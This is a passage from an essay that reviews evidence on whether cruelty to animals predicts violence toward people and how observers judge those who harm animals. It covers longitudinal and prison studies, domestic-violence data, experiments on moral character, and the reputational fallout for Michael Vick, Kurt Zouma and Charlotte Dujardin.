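Studies that follow people over time provide stronger evidence. Researchers asked 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix whether they had ever hurt an animal on purpose, then tracked their offending for seven years. Those who said yes later committed more violent crime and, to almost the same degree, more property and drug crime. The association with violence remained after the researchers controlled for ten features of family life, such as parents' fighting and drug use. It disappeared when they controlled for early misbehaviour,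 psychopathic traits, a habit of excusing wrongdoing, an expectation that crime would be rewarding and a lack of consideration for others. DeLisi reports a similar pattern for the triad as a whole among the California murderers. Conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently violate rules and other people's rights, accounted for 91 per cent of the triad's effect on their age at first arrest.

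Controls like these weaken the claim that cruelty to animals hardens people toward humans, because they suggest that callous people hurt both without one causing the other. Cruelty to animals can still signal how someone will treat people, because an observer who can't give a stranger a psychopathy test can use his cruelty as evidence of psychopathic traits.

The graduation hypothesis still has some support. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera reviewed 32 studies and concluded that the findings fit both it and the general deviance account. Repeated cruelty in childhood predicted later violence against people, as did two specific acts, drowning animals and having sex with them. Trentham's 2016 study of 257 inmates, which they cite, found that repeated childhood cruelty predicted repeated adult violence, while race, education and childhood residence did not. But general deviance would also predict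 worse later behaviour from a very cruel boy, because he is presumably more callous than a boy who once threw a stone at a cat. A small hardening effect will be hard to rule out because researchers can't randomly assign children to be cruel to animals.

Some evidence also suggests that abusers' indifference is partly specific to animals. *Factors that distinguish aggression toward animals from other antisocial behaviors*, a survey of 384 people in the community, compared animal abusers with other offenders. The two groups had similar social backgrounds, but the abusers had seen more animals harmed or killed in childhood. They also had less empathy for animals and lower self-esteem. If some abusers lack empathy only for animals, an observer who concludes that they are callous towards everyone will be wrong.

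### Pets in violent relationships

The link is probably easiest to see in homes where one partner abuses the other. *Animal Abuse as an Indicator of Domestic Violence* (Mota-Rojas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian study by Volant and colleagues in which 52.9 per cent of women who had experienced domestic violence said their partner had abused a pet, compared with none of the women in a community sample. Alleyne and Parfitt report two studies of people in treatment or before the courts for violence against a partner, in which 41 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women admitted abusing an animal as adults.

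People often harm animals to hurt or control another person. Michelle Cleary and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that abusers harm animals to control, intimidate, upset or retaliate against their partners, and that fear for an animal affects whether victims leave. Cat Protection, the charity that funded the review, summarizes it in *Researchers find link between animal abuse and intimate partner violence*. Alleyne and Parfitt add that harming a pet works better as a tactic when the victim is more attached to it.

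Threatening an animal can be part of violence against a person, and neither graduation nor general deviance describes this very well. For example, a man might tell his girlfriend that he will kill her cat if she moves out. He need not have practised on other animals first, and he may be gentle with his own dog. Anyone who hears about the threat learns something important about how he treats people, whatever it reveals about his attitude to cats.

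It is unclear how often people who are violent to their partners also harm or threaten animals. *The Link between Family Violence and Animal Cruelty* (2022), a review of 61 articles, includes studies in which anywhere from 3 to 89 per cent of survivors said that a partner had done so. In most of the studies that adjusted for factors such as income and exposure to other violence, the association between family violence and animal cruelty was no longer statistically significant. The association may still exist, because a small study can easily miss a real one, and adjusting for other violence in the home may remove part of what the researchers were trying to measure. But the adjusted results are a good reason to doubt the highest figures, which come from women who had already sought help.

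Police data are less selective, although they cover only what people report. Addington (2022) analysed more than 8,700 animal cruelty offences in FBI data. About two-thirds were cases of neglect, and only 3 per cent of those involved another crime. One in five of the intentional cases involved another crime, and almost 40 per cent of these additional offences were violence against a person. So roughly 8 per cent of intentional cruelty incidents included violence against a person. A research brief from American University reported that about 84 per cent of cases combining animal cruelty with violence against a partner or relative involved intentional abuse of the animal.

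An observer should therefore distinguish a man who beats his dog from one who fails to feed it. Neglect may result from illness, poverty or old age, and it seems to be a much weaker sign that someone is violent to people.

### Prison samples, memory and definitions

The literature contains less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. Of the 32 studies that Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera reviewed, 18 used prison inmates and 28 used non-random samples. Six of the papers used the same 180 inmates, and another four shared a different group of 261, so these ten papers cover 441 men in total, all of them in American prisons.

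Studies of prisoners alone cannot show how likely a boy who is cruel to animals is to become violent, which is what his neighbours want to know. Suppose that 1,000 boys torment animals and 950 of them grow up to be peaceful. A researcher who interviews only prisoners may correctly find that the violent ones were crueller as boys than the others were, but she will never meet most of the 950.

Most of the studies also asked adults to remember their childhoods. A man with several convictions for assault may describe himself as having always been vicious, while a man with no convictions may have forgotten that he hurt animals as a child.

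Estimates of how many people are cruel to animals vary so much that the studies cannot all be measuring the same thing. In Felthous and Kellert's interviews, 72 per cent of the ordinary men reported at least one cruel act in childhood. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite a survey of 43,000 American adults in which 2 per cent reported ever having been cruel to an animal, and records of 81,000 young offenders in which the figure was 0.6 per cent. Young offenders are unlikely to be kinder to animals than everyone else, so researchers probably find more cruelty when they ask about it in detail.

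Wauthier and Williams (2021) reviewed 69 publications in *Understanding and conceptualizing childhood animal harm*. They agree that repeated or extreme cruelty is associated with later violence, but they note that many definitions of cruelty cover only severe acts. Findings about children who burn cats may therefore not apply to the many more who pull a cat's tail.

The usual definition of cruelty also excludes whatever a society accepts. Many researchers follow the psychologist Frank Ascione, who defined cruelty as socially unacceptable behaviour that intentionally causes an animal unnecessary suffering or death. Legal hunting and ordinary farming don't count, so most of these studies would record a slaughterhouse worker who has killed thousands of pigs as having no history of cruelty. This definition may partly explain the link between cruelty to animals and violence to people, because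 someone who hurts animals in ways that everyone around him condemns is willing to break rules, and people who break one rule tend to break others.

### Data from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added larger samples and more official figures, but it has not resolved these problems. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* (McDonald, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,072 American adults, 28.2 per cent of whom had, as children, seen or heard someone in their household hurt a pet on purpose. It sorted people into groups with similar childhoods: one with little adversity, one with violence between people, and one with both violence between people and cruelty to animals. No separate group emerged for cruelty to animals alone, which suggests that cruelty and violence tend to occur in the same homes. The survey did not depend on prisoners,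 but it relied on memory, counted even rare events, and did not show that the same person had hurt both the pets and the people.

*Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence* (March 2026) calls for studies that follow children into adulthood and record how severe the cruelty was and when it happened. Forty years earlier, Felthous and Kellert had asked for long-term studies of cruel children.

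*Animal instinct*, a Daily Mirror article (Farhoud, 2025), reported that four in five people convicted of wildlife crimes in Britain had also committed or had links to other serious offences. The National Wildlife Crime Unit checked 128 offenders from 2024 against police records. The article presented this as evidence that harm to animals spreads to humans, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many burglars or drunk drivers have similar records. Poaching may also be a business for people who are already professional criminals.

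Another recent figure points to a lower risk. *Animal Welfare*, a minister's written answer to Parliament for the Ministry of Justice (Richards, 2026), puts the proven reoffending rate for animal cruelty offenders at 15.9 per cent in 2023/24, up from 12.9 per cent in 2019/20. The rate covers new offences of every kind, so fewer than one in six offenders were proven to have reoffended, violently or not. It leaves out crimes that nobody reported or proved, and many partners of violent men never go to the police.

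In a December 2025 report on partner violence, a committee of the Ontario legislature recognized that mistreatment of animals can occur alongside partner violence and child abuse, according to the University of Guelph opinion piece *Animal Maltreatment and Family Violence Often Happen Together*.

### Prejudice and belief in human supremacy

Most people never torture an animal or assault anyone, but milder attitudes towards animals and people might also go together. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) examined a 2008 survey of 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that humans were meant to rule over nature, and which groups they would not like to have as neighbours.

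People who did not want a neighbour of another race expressed stronger belief in human supremacy, with an odds ratio of 1.28. After Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics, the ratio was 1.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.30. If half of unprejudiced people believed in human supremacy, about 55 per cent of otherwise similar people who reject neighbours of another race would believe in it. This difference is small, so learning that someone believes in human supremacy should hardly change an observer's view of whether he is racist.

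Jaeger also counted how many marginalized groups each person rejected, including immigrants, Muslims, Jews and gay people. The odds ratio was 1.14 for each standard deviation increase in this count, or 1.12 with controls. When he added groups such as heavy drinkers and political extremists to the count, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, or 1.08 with controls.

The survey measured belief in human supremacy with one statement, and agreeing with it is a weak proxy for how people treat animals. A devout farmer might agree that God gave humans dominion over nature and conclude that he must look after his cows. Being religious predicted agreement with the statement almost as strongly as racial prejudice did.

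Jaeger's second study used questions closer to the treatment of animals. He compared 1,566 Dutch people's views on immigrants with their views on meat from conventional chicken and pig farms. More prejudiced people viewed this meat more favourably, but the correlation was only 0.22, so prejudice accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in attitudes. After controls, each standard deviation of prejudice was associated with 29 per cent higher odds of calling oneself a meat-eater, but there was no clear association between prejudice and thinking that eating such meat was morally acceptable.

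The most likely explanation, like general deviance, relies on a shared cause. Some people prefer societies in which some groups dominate others, a trait psychologists call social dominance orientation. Jaeger cites work by Dhont and colleagues, who found that speciesism and ethnic prejudice were correlated, but no longer significantly once they accounted for this trait. A later study by Jackson still found some association.

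### How much an observer can learn

People who have been cruel to animals can be more likely than others to be violent to people, even if most of them are not. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5 per cent of people are violent to other people, and that 20 per cent of violent people have been cruel to animals, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. Then about 21 per cent of those who have been cruel to animals would be violent to people.

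In a town of 1,000 adults, 50 are violent, and 10 of those have been cruel to animals. Of the 950 who are not violent, 38 have been cruel to animals. So 10 of the 48 people who have been cruel to animals, or about 21 per cent, are violent.

Learning that a man has been cruel to animals therefore makes it about four times as likely that he is violent, but 38 of the 48 people who have been cruel to animals are not violent. Learning that he has never been cruel to animals lowers the probability that he is violent only from 5 per cent to about 4.2 per cent, because 40 of the 50 violent people haven't been either.

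The result depends on what counts as cruelty. Felthous and Kellert found substantial cruelty among 50 per cent of aggressive prisoners and 6 per cent of ordinary men. If we keep the 5 per cent and use these figures, the probability rises to about 30 per cent. This is probably too high for the general population, because Felthous and Kellert chose unusually aggressive men. With their figures for any cruel act, the probability stays at about 5 per cent.

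Whether a 21 per cent chance should matter to an observer depends on what she stands to lose. A couple choosing between two otherwise equally good babysitters can reasonably reject the one who used to burn cats, because they lose almost nothing by picking the other, but a judge could not reasonably imprison him for assault on the same evidence. Since people can usually choose other tenants, employees and partners, it can be sensible to avoid everyone with a history of cruelty to animals, even though most of the people they avoid would never have hurt them.

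The sign is also less informative to someone who already knows a lot about the person. If the general deviance hypothesis is right, cruelty to animals largely reflects the same traits as a record of theft and fighting. A probation officer who has read a man's file may therefore learn little from hearing that he kicked a dog, while a woman on a first date with him may learn a lot.

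## How observers judge a person who harms animals

People treat cruelty to animals as evidence of bad character. In some experiments, participants thought worse of a man who attacked an animal than of a man who attacked a person, even though they considered the attack on the person more wrong. Most of this evidence comes from ratings of made-up characters. There is less evidence that people treat someone differently after learning that they harmed an animal.

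### The man who beats his girlfriend's cat

In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) wanted to explain why people get so angry about misconduct that does little damage. One of their examples is John Thain, a chief executive of Merrill Lynch, who spent $28,000 of the company's money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. The curtains caused far more anger than his yearly pay of $83.1 million. The researchers suspected that people cared less about the curtains' cost than about what buying them revealed about Thain.

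This explanation holds only if people judge character separately from acts. To test this, the researchers asked 68 undergraduates to compare two men, John and Robert. Each man learns that his girlfriend has been sleeping with someone else and becomes overwhelmed with rage. John then beats up his girlfriend, while Robert beats up his girlfriend's cat.

The students answered on a scale from 1 (definitely John) to 7 (definitely Robert), so a 4 meant they saw no difference. When the researchers asked whose actions were more immoral, the average answer was 3.04, about a point towards the man who beat his girlfriend. They also asked eight questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic, which was more "sick and twisted", and which was more likely to help the homeless. The average for these was 4.47, about half a point towards the man who beat the cat. Both averages were further from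 4 than chance would easily explain, and 76 per cent of the students individually showed the pattern.

People who see two men side by side, as in this design, may look for differences that they would otherwise ignore. The researchers therefore ran a second study, in which each of 273 adults judged only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning worse. Beforehand, the participants read about an exam cheat, a con artist who took old people's savings and a drunk driver in a hit-and-run. This gave them something to compare the beating with, so that they wouldn't all choose the top of the scale.

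| What participants rated | Man who beat the cat | Man who beat his girlfriend |
|---|---|---|
| The act | 73 | 80 |
| The man's character | 61 | 51 |

The pattern was the same, but neither difference was very large. If we compared a random participant who rated the cat-beater's character with a random one who rated the woman-beater's, the cat-beater would get the harsher rating about 64 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For the act itself, beating the woman would get the harsher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

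The rarity of beating a cat does not seem to explain this result. People tend to draw stronger conclusions from rare behaviour, and the students in the original study did think beating a cat was rarer than beating a girlfriend. But how much rarer they thought it was had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how badly they judged the cat-beater's character, and the gap between judgements of act and character remained when the researchers controlled for rarity.

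This test is useful but not conclusive. On average the students were quite sure that beating a cat was rarer, so the comparison group of students who disagreed may have been small. An act can also be rare without revealing anything about whether someone is cruel, such as riding a unicycle to work. The students may have believed that many jealous men could hit an unfaithful girlfriend but that only a sadist would beat her cat. The researchers did not ask about this, and they leave open why cruelty to animals seems so revealing.

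Another possible explanation is that the cat is innocent. John attacks the person who betrayed him, while Robert attacks a bystander. A man who takes out his anger on whoever is nearby is dangerous to everyone he lives with, not mainly to people who wrong him. Perhaps the students would have thought just as badly of Robert if he had beaten his girlfriend's little brother. Neither study included a man who attacked an innocent person, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the victim was an animal. If only innocence mattered, the finding would apply to helpless victims of any kind.

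At least one study has replicated this result. In *Beyond Purity*, Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2016) repeated the side-by-side comparison with 87 American adults, having published their analysis plan in advance. The average was 3.43 for the act and 4.31 for character, so the pattern was the same but weaker. But they used the same story about the same two men, so the replication is better evidence about that story than about cruelty to animals in general.

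### Disgust and anger

Giner-Sorolla and Chapman repeated the experiment to study what people feel about the two men. They expected anger to depend mostly on what someone did and the consequences, and disgust mostly on what kind of person he seemed to be.

If they are right, disgust may affect reputation more than anger does. Anger tends to make people confront someone, while disgust tends to make them keep away. A woman who is angry with her neighbour for denting her car wants him to pay for it, and may be friendly once he has. If she finds him disgusting, she may not want to deal with him at all.

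Anger and disgust are hard to measure separately because people use the words almost interchangeably. In this study, ratings of anger words and disgust words correlated at 0.95. The researchers therefore relied on photographs of angry and disgusted faces, and asked participants which man made them feel more like the people in the pictures. These answers correlated at only 0.36.

On the same scale from 1 to 7, a score of 4 meant that participants felt the same about both men. Disgust averaged 4.36, leaning towards the man who beat the cat, and anger averaged 3.63, leaning towards the man who beat his girlfriend. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, but neither average was significantly different from 4. In *Corrigendum*, a short correction to the paper, Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2017) put the distances of these averages from 4 at 0.20 and 0.19 standard deviations,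 which is small.

Participants who felt more disgust towards the cat-beater also tended to think worse of his character, while anger made little difference. Judgements of the act were related to anger and disgust about equally, although the researchers had expected them to be related mainly to anger.

Two further experiments, which did not involve animals, give stronger support. In one, 139 students at an English university each read eight stories, which varied in whether a character wanted to harm someone, whether he expected to and whether he did. A wish to do harm increased disgust, even when no harm occurred. Actual harm increased anger but not disgust.

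In the other experiment, 158 Americans each read about someone who either wanted to do harm and failed, or did harm without wanting to. When they had to choose between the angry and disgusted faces, 71 per cent chose disgust for the person who wanted to do harm, and 45 per cent for the person who did it unintentionally. The gap was larger among participants reporting their feelings about the person (74 against 37 per cent) than among those reporting their feelings about the act (67 against 54 per cent, which could easily be chance). In a conference poster, *Moral Disgust Is Elicited By Bad Moral Character, Not Merely Impurity Violations*, Schaeffer and Wiggins (2019) pooled this experiment with two replications of their own and also concluded that bad character can provoke disgust.

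These results suggest that motive strongly affects how people judge someone who harms animals. A boy who throws stones at a cat and misses may disgust his neighbours more than a driver who kills one by accident. Someone who harms many animals only as a by-product of making cheap food would presumably cause little disgust.

These results call for caution. All the experiments provoked both anger and disgust, so they only show which was relatively stronger. Psychologists also still disagree about whether people who express disgust at immoral conduct are mostly just angry. And nobody in these experiments had a chance to avoid or confront anyone. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman suggest giving people that chance in future work, which would be a much better test of whether disgust leads to shunning.

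### The cancer researcher and the pet groomer

Beating a cat is cruel and serves no purpose, but observers may also think worse of someone who harms animals for a purpose the observers approve of. Uhlmann, Tannenbaum and Diermeier call this effect cold-hearted prosociality.

In one study, 79 people compared two women, Karen and Lisa. Karen works in a laboratory that develops drugs for breast cancer. She exposes mice to radiation to give them tumours, then injects them with experimental drugs. Lisa works in a shop that sells expensive pets, where she shampoos gerbils and ties bows on them.

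The participants strongly agreed that Karen's work did more good. Their average rating was 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, where lower numbers favoured Karen and 4 was neutral. But they thought somewhat worse of her character, with an average of 4.56 when asked which woman was more caring, kind-hearted, cold-hearted or aggressive. The advantage for Karen's acts was about 1.5 standard deviations, and the disadvantage for her character was about 0.6.

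The study had only 79 participants, and many findings in psychology disappear when someone else repeats the experiment, but this one has been checked unusually thoroughly. *The Pipeline Project*, by Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues, describes how 25 research groups repeated ten experiments on moral judgement by Uhlmann and his collaborators. Most replication projects test findings that are already famous, but this one tested everything Uhlmann's team was working on in August 2014, before any of it was published.

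Uhlmann's team chose groups with suitable expertise and participants, so that nobody could easily blame a failed replication on poor execution. Each group used the original materials, and its data went to a central account. The organizers registered their analysis in advance for all but one site and excluded no participants. They then compared the pooled results with the originals in several ways, such as checking whether an effect was in the same direction, whether it was statistically significant, and whether it was large enough for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

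Six of the ten findings passed every test, including cold-hearted prosociality and a finding about an animal-rights activist caught hunting. Two others held up with reservations, and two failed. Uhlmann's team picked the groups, which became co-authors, so the groups may have hoped to confirm the findings. Schweinsberg and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the registered analysis and public data left little room to bias the results. The two failures also suggest that the groups weren't simply confirming the original findings.

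The results for Karen and Lisa hardly changed in a much larger sample.

| Sample | People | Whose acts are better (below 4 favours the cancer researcher) | Whose character is worse (above 4 means the cancer researcher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 79 | 2.04 | 4.56 |
| All replications | 3,016 | 2.21 | 4.45 |
| Replications in the US | 2,371 | 2.19 | 4.47 |
| Replications outside the US | 539 | 2.31 | 4.38 |

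The last two rows leave out people who did not answer all the questions. In the replications, Karen's character was rated about 0.46 standard deviations lower, a modest effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Karen's work is an accepted form of harm. It is legal, and the participants clearly thought it did a lot of good. So observers can think someone is a colder person for harming animals without condemning what she does.

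But it is not clear how much this would harm Karen. The questions were about warmth, and a person can seem cold without seeming dishonest or dangerous. People might prefer Lisa as a flatmate but not care which of the two was their accountant. Lisa also spends her working day being gentle with small animals, so people may have thought her unusually warm rather than Karen unusually cold. A comparison with someone who tests the same drugs on cells in a dish would have shown whether harming the mice made the difference. Schweinsberg and colleagues do mention an earlier experiment in which the effect still appeared when people judged the two kinds of worker separately, so it does not depend on seeing them side by side.

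In another of the ten studies, researchers asked 158 people, recruited at Yale and Northwestern universities, to suppose that hell exists and to estimate what share of various groups would go there. The average estimate for people who kick their dogs when they have had a bad day was 59 per cent, the same as for drug dealers and higher than for car thieves (50 per cent), top corporate executives (42 per cent) or shoplifters (39 per cent). Participants therefore ranked kicking a dog, which often doesn't involve the police, alongside drug dealing, a serious crime. This is only a rough measure, because the question is a bit silly and participants knew nothing else about these people.

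### Whether people in other cultures judge the same way

Most participants in these experiments were from the United States and western Europe. Tannenbaum and colleagues recognize this as a limitation, because people in East Asia are more likely to explain a person's behavior by his situation rather than his character. An observer who thinks Robert beat the cat because he had just received terrible news will infer less about Robert's character from the beating.

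Tannenbaum and colleagues guess that cultures differ less in how they judge moral character, since people everywhere need to know whom they can trust. They cite an unpublished study in which Americans and Indians drew equally negative conclusions about an executive who received frivolous perks. This gives their guess some support, but perks may well be easier to interpret across cultures than the treatment of animals.

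The Pipeline Project had research groups in six countries, including China, but the only groups outside the United States that repeated the study of Karen and Lisa were in Germany and France. The effect was slightly smaller there than in the United States. This suggests that the effect extends to western Europe, but the project did not test it in countries where people's relations with animals are very different.

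A study of tipping from the same project shows how much local custom can matter. Participants read about a diner who owed a tip of about $15. Some read that he left $14 in notes, and others that he left the full $15 in a large bag of pennies. Americans thought considerably worse of the man who left pennies, by 0.74 standard deviations, while Dutch participants thought worse of the man who left $14, by 0.46. The most likely reason is that tipping customs differ between the two countries, although the researchers only thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

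Something similar might be true of dogs. In a place where most people treat dogs as family, a man who kicks his dog is breaking a strong norm, and people who do that may be unusually callous. The same kick would reveal much less about him in a place where most people keep dogs to guard the yard and kick them when they get in the way. People there could be just as good at judging character and still think no worse of him.

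Studies of how people react to animal abuse do not always measure what they think of the abuser. Participants in *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, a 2025 study, reported which of nine things they would do to help an abused animal. Someone might rescue a dog without drawing any conclusion about its owner, or decide never to speak to the owner again but do nothing to help the dog.

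### From opinions to treatment

Disapproving of a fictional man costs nothing, whereas avoiding a real one can be inconvenient or expensive.

Tannenbaum and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment, although it was about executives rather than animals. They asked 81 adults to help choose a chief executive from two candidates with similar backgrounds. One wanted a salary of $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million a year plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. The bonus was cash for some participants, a marble table for others, and a marble table engraved with the candidate's portrait for the rest.

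Participants preferred the cheaper candidate when the bonus was cash, but when it was a table, they preferred to pay almost $1 million a year more for his rival. The portrait strengthened this preference. Participants also thought that asking for a table revealed more about a candidate than asking for a high salary, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the effect on how they evaluated the candidates.

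So people may be willing to give up a lot to avoid someone whose character they distrust. But the company was imaginary, and the participants weren't spending their own money. The table also suggested vanity and poor judgement, which are directly relevant to running a company, so it's less clear that participants would have paid an extra $1 million to avoid a candidate who had once kicked a dog.

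Another study from the Pipeline Project tested how people judge someone who treats one group worse than another. One manager ignores all his employees when they greet him. The other chats happily with his white employees but ignores the black ones, who make up about 20 per cent of the staff. The second manager snubs far fewer people, but participants thought he was the worse person, and the replications with about 3,000 people confirmed this. In the original study, 46 people also said which man they would rather have as a friend, a colleague or their daughter's boyfriend, and on average they preferred the one who was rude to everyone.

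People seem to judge character by what someone's behavior shows about their attitudes, rather than by the total harm they do. A person who is unpleasant to only one group reveals what they think of that group, while unpleasantness to everyone might reflect shyness or bad manners.

*Speciesism, generalized prejudice, and perceptions of prejudiced others* (Everett, Caviola and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies comparing how participants saw people with high or low levels of speciesism (giving animals less moral weight), racism, sexism and homophobia. Participants thought worse of speciesists, just as they did of people with the other prejudices. They also expected speciesists to be more prejudiced in general and more supportive of some social groups dominating others.

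One of the studies measured behaviour as well as opinions, using a dictator game. In its usual form, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Suppose Priya gets £10 and gives Tom £3. Tom cannot reward or punish her, so the gift is a fairly good measure of how much she wants to benefit him. According to *Prejudice And Speciesism Becoming More Recognizable*, a summary by Faunalytics, a group that does research for animal advocates, participants could give some of their pay for taking part to a fellow participant, and they gave less to speciesists and to homophobes.

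This experiment is the closest to indirect reciprocity of those discussed here. Participants learned how someone regarded animals, then treated that person worse when real money was involved. But the experiment has important limits as evidence about reputation.

Withholding a gift is an easier way to penalize someone than shunning a good customer or a talented employee, because the person withholding it keeps the money instead of giving something up. The stakes were also presumably small, since the money came out of participants' payment for the study. A better test would let participants choose whom to do business with and make the speciesist the more profitable partner.

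The participants were also reacting to someone's opinions, not to cruelty. A widely used speciesism scale includes the statement that it is acceptable to do medical experiments on animals that we wouldn't do on any human. Many people who would never hurt a cat agree with this, but they rarely say so, and someone who does may seem odder or harsher than he is. If people saw what a person did instead of reading about his views, the penalty might be much larger for a man who beat his dog and close to zero for one who ate a lot of meat.

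Faunalytics overinterprets the study when it concludes that people are clearly aware that it is wrong to mistreat animals. A participant might have given less to a speciesist because she cared about animals, or because she assumed he was a racist. Participants did tend to make such assumptions. These had some basis, but Jaeger found only a weak link between the two attitudes, so anyone who takes speciesism as a sign of racism will often be wrong.

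### Outrage and prison sentences

In *Harming Cats and Dogs*, Burke, Peter-Hagene and colleagues (2023) asked people eligible for jury service to read about the abuse of a cat, a dog, a woman or a baby. Participants were about equally outraged on behalf of the woman, the cat and the dog, and more outraged on behalf of the baby. But they were less likely to favour prison when the victim was an animal.

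This fits reasonably well with the results for the cat-beater. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked people questions about the act, including how much punishment it deserved, and on the whole people judged beating a cat less severely than beating a girlfriend. If jurors choose sentences mainly by how wrong they think the act was, a man who beats a cat may get a lighter sentence than a man who beats his girlfriend, even if his neighbours think he is the worse man. Much of the penalty for cruelty to animals might then come from landlords, employers and friends rather than the courts.

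This is only one interpretation, because Burke and colleagues measured outrage rather than judgements of character. Participants may also have known that courts seldom imprison people for hurting animals, and adjusted their answers to what seemed normal.

Participants' outrage at the abuse of a human depended on how immoral they thought the abuse was, while their outrage at the abuse of an animal depended on how much they thought the animal had suffered. Similarly, participants in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* consistently rated torturing an animal as worse than killing it, but were much more inclined to say that killing was worse when the victim was human. The more capable of feeling they thought a victim was, the more they tended to consider torture worse than killing.

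People who hear about cruelty to an animal seem to care about what the animal went through as well as whether the abuser is a threat to them. This would give them a reason to condemn him even if they never expected to meet him. But this concern depends on how much pain they think the animal felt, so it may do little to protect animals' lives. A man who torments his dog for an hour and lets it live would probably provoke more outrage than a man who has a healthy dog painlessly put down because he is moving house.

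## What public exposure for animal cruelty has cost well-known people

Four well-known cases suggest how people act outside the laboratory, when shunning someone would hurt their own interests. A club that drops a good player may lose matches, and a sponsor that drops a champion wastes the money it has spent on her.

In three of these cases, courts or sporting bodies imposed some of the losses. They did so because the person broke a rule, and they might have done the same even if nobody had thought worse of the person. Losses are good evidence about reputation only when they were imposed by people who were free to keep dealing with the person as before.

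### Michael Vick's dogfighting ring

In 2007 Michael Vick was the star quarterback of the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. That April, police searched a house he owned in Virginia for drugs and found evidence of dogfighting. The public never saw a video of Vick hurting a dog. Much of the case against him came from his three co-defendants, who pleaded guilty that summer. According to *A look at the dogfighting case against Michael Vick*, a timeline on the National Football League's website, one of them said Vick had helped drown or hang dogs that fought badly.

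Vick then pleaded guilty too. According to ABA Journal's *Michael Vick Gets 23-Month Sentence for Dogfighting Conspiracy*, he had paid for most of the operation and helped kill six to eight dogs, and he agreed to pay more than $928,000. KPBS (2007) reported that the judge, who was not convinced that Vick had taken full responsibility, sentenced him to 23 months in prison and three years' probation. The league suspended him indefinitely.

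Nike chose to cancel Vick's sponsorship contract. The public was divided. The Sun Journal described crowds outside the court, some holding up pictures of mauled dogs and others cheering him and complaining that the outcry had gone too far.

It is hard to say how much of Vick's fall was due to reputation. He filed for bankruptcy in 2008, but he was in prison and couldn't have played football even with his reputation intact. His career after his release is more informative. The Philadelphia Eagles signed him in August 2009, two years after his suspension. By 2011 he had a new six-year contract, reportedly worth up to $100 million, and Nike was sponsoring him again.

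Vick is now head coach at Norfolk State, a university in Virginia. His second season ended on 21 November 2026 with his first conference win (Davis, 2026, *Norfolk State caps off campaign with Vick's first career MEAC coaching victory*). Two weeks earlier, *Mike Vick, Norfolk State lose after his order was ignored* (Florio, 2026) introduced him as one of a growing number of former professionals who coach college teams.

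### Kurt Zouma and his brother

In February 2022, Yoan Zouma filmed his brother Kurt, a defender for the English football club West Ham United, kicking a pet cat across a kitchen and slapping its head. Yoan had arranged a date with a woman and shared the footage with her beforehand. She cancelled and told him that hitting a cat like that was not OK, according to Prothom Alo's *West Ham's Zouma handed community service for kicking pet cat*. This is a clear example of an observer acting on evidence of cruelty, although the man she avoided had only filmed it.

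The video soon reached social media. Kurt Zouma pleaded guilty to causing unnecessary suffering. The court gave him 180 hours of community service, banned him from keeping cats for five years and ordered him to pay nearly £9,000 in costs. He also lost a sponsorship deal with Adidas (DW, *Footballer banned from keeping cats over cruelty*, 2022).

His club was more forgiving. West Ham fined him two weeks' wages, the most it could, but its manager kept picking him whenever he was fit. By contrast, Dagenham & Redbridge, a club in a much lower league, suspended his brother Yoan, who had filmed him kicking the cat. Yoan also got 140 hours of community service for his part. OutKick's *West Ham's Kurt Zouma Sentenced 180 Hours Community Service* reports both clubs' decisions.

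West Ham made Kurt Zouma its captain in 2023. He later moved to a club in Saudi Arabia, but he was nearly 30 by then and often injured, so the move probably had little to do with his cruelty to the cat.

### Charlotte Dujardin's training session

Charlotte Dujardin has won three Olympic gold medals for Britain in dressage, a sport in which riders guide horses through precise movements. In July 2024, days before the Paris Olympics, a whistleblower sent the sport's governing body a video of her whipping a horse around the legs during a lesson several years earlier. The whistleblower's lawyer said his client did not feel like a hero but wanted to save dressage, according to The Nightly's *Who leaked the ‘horse-whipping’ video that ended British Golden Girl’s Olympics dream*.

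Dujardin withdrew from the Olympics and said she was "deeply ashamed" (RNZ, 2024). The FEI (2024), which governs international horse sports, counted more than 20 hits in the video. It suspended her for a year and fined her 10,000 Swiss francs, taking into account her clean record and her withdrawal. UK Sport (2024) suspended her eligibility for public funding.

Private organizations cut ties with Charlotte Dujardin without waiting for a verdict. At least three sponsors dropped her: a maker of riding helmets, an insurer and a Danish equipment company. Brooke, a horse welfare charity, removed her as an ambassador as soon as it learned of the video, according to *Charlotte Dujardin no longer a Brooke Ambassador* (Hurford-Jones, 2024).

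Horse & Hound's *Charlotte Dujardin returns to competition after one-year suspension* reports that Dujardin returned on 27 July 2025 and won both her classes. That October she won two international classes on Brave Heart II, a horse whose owner, Ellie McCarthy, had previously competed on him herself. Horse & Hound's *Charlotte Dujardin’s winning international comeback* reports that British Dressage's international director said she looked forward to seeing the new partnership do well. McCarthy's decision to lend Dujardin the horse is perhaps the most striking sign of her recovery, because it required McCarthy to trust her with him.

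In 2026 Dujardin narrowly missed Britain's team for the World Championships. She was one of eight riders shortlisted, and only one of the four places was really open. After two wins in July, her average score in the most important test was 73.16 per cent, just above Fiona Bigwood's 72.9 per cent, according to Horse & Hound's *Charlotte Dujardin throws fourth World Championships spot wide open*. The selectors chose Bigwood in what British Dressage's director called "an extremely close call", according to Eurodressage's *British Team Announced for 2026 World Championships Dressage* (2026).

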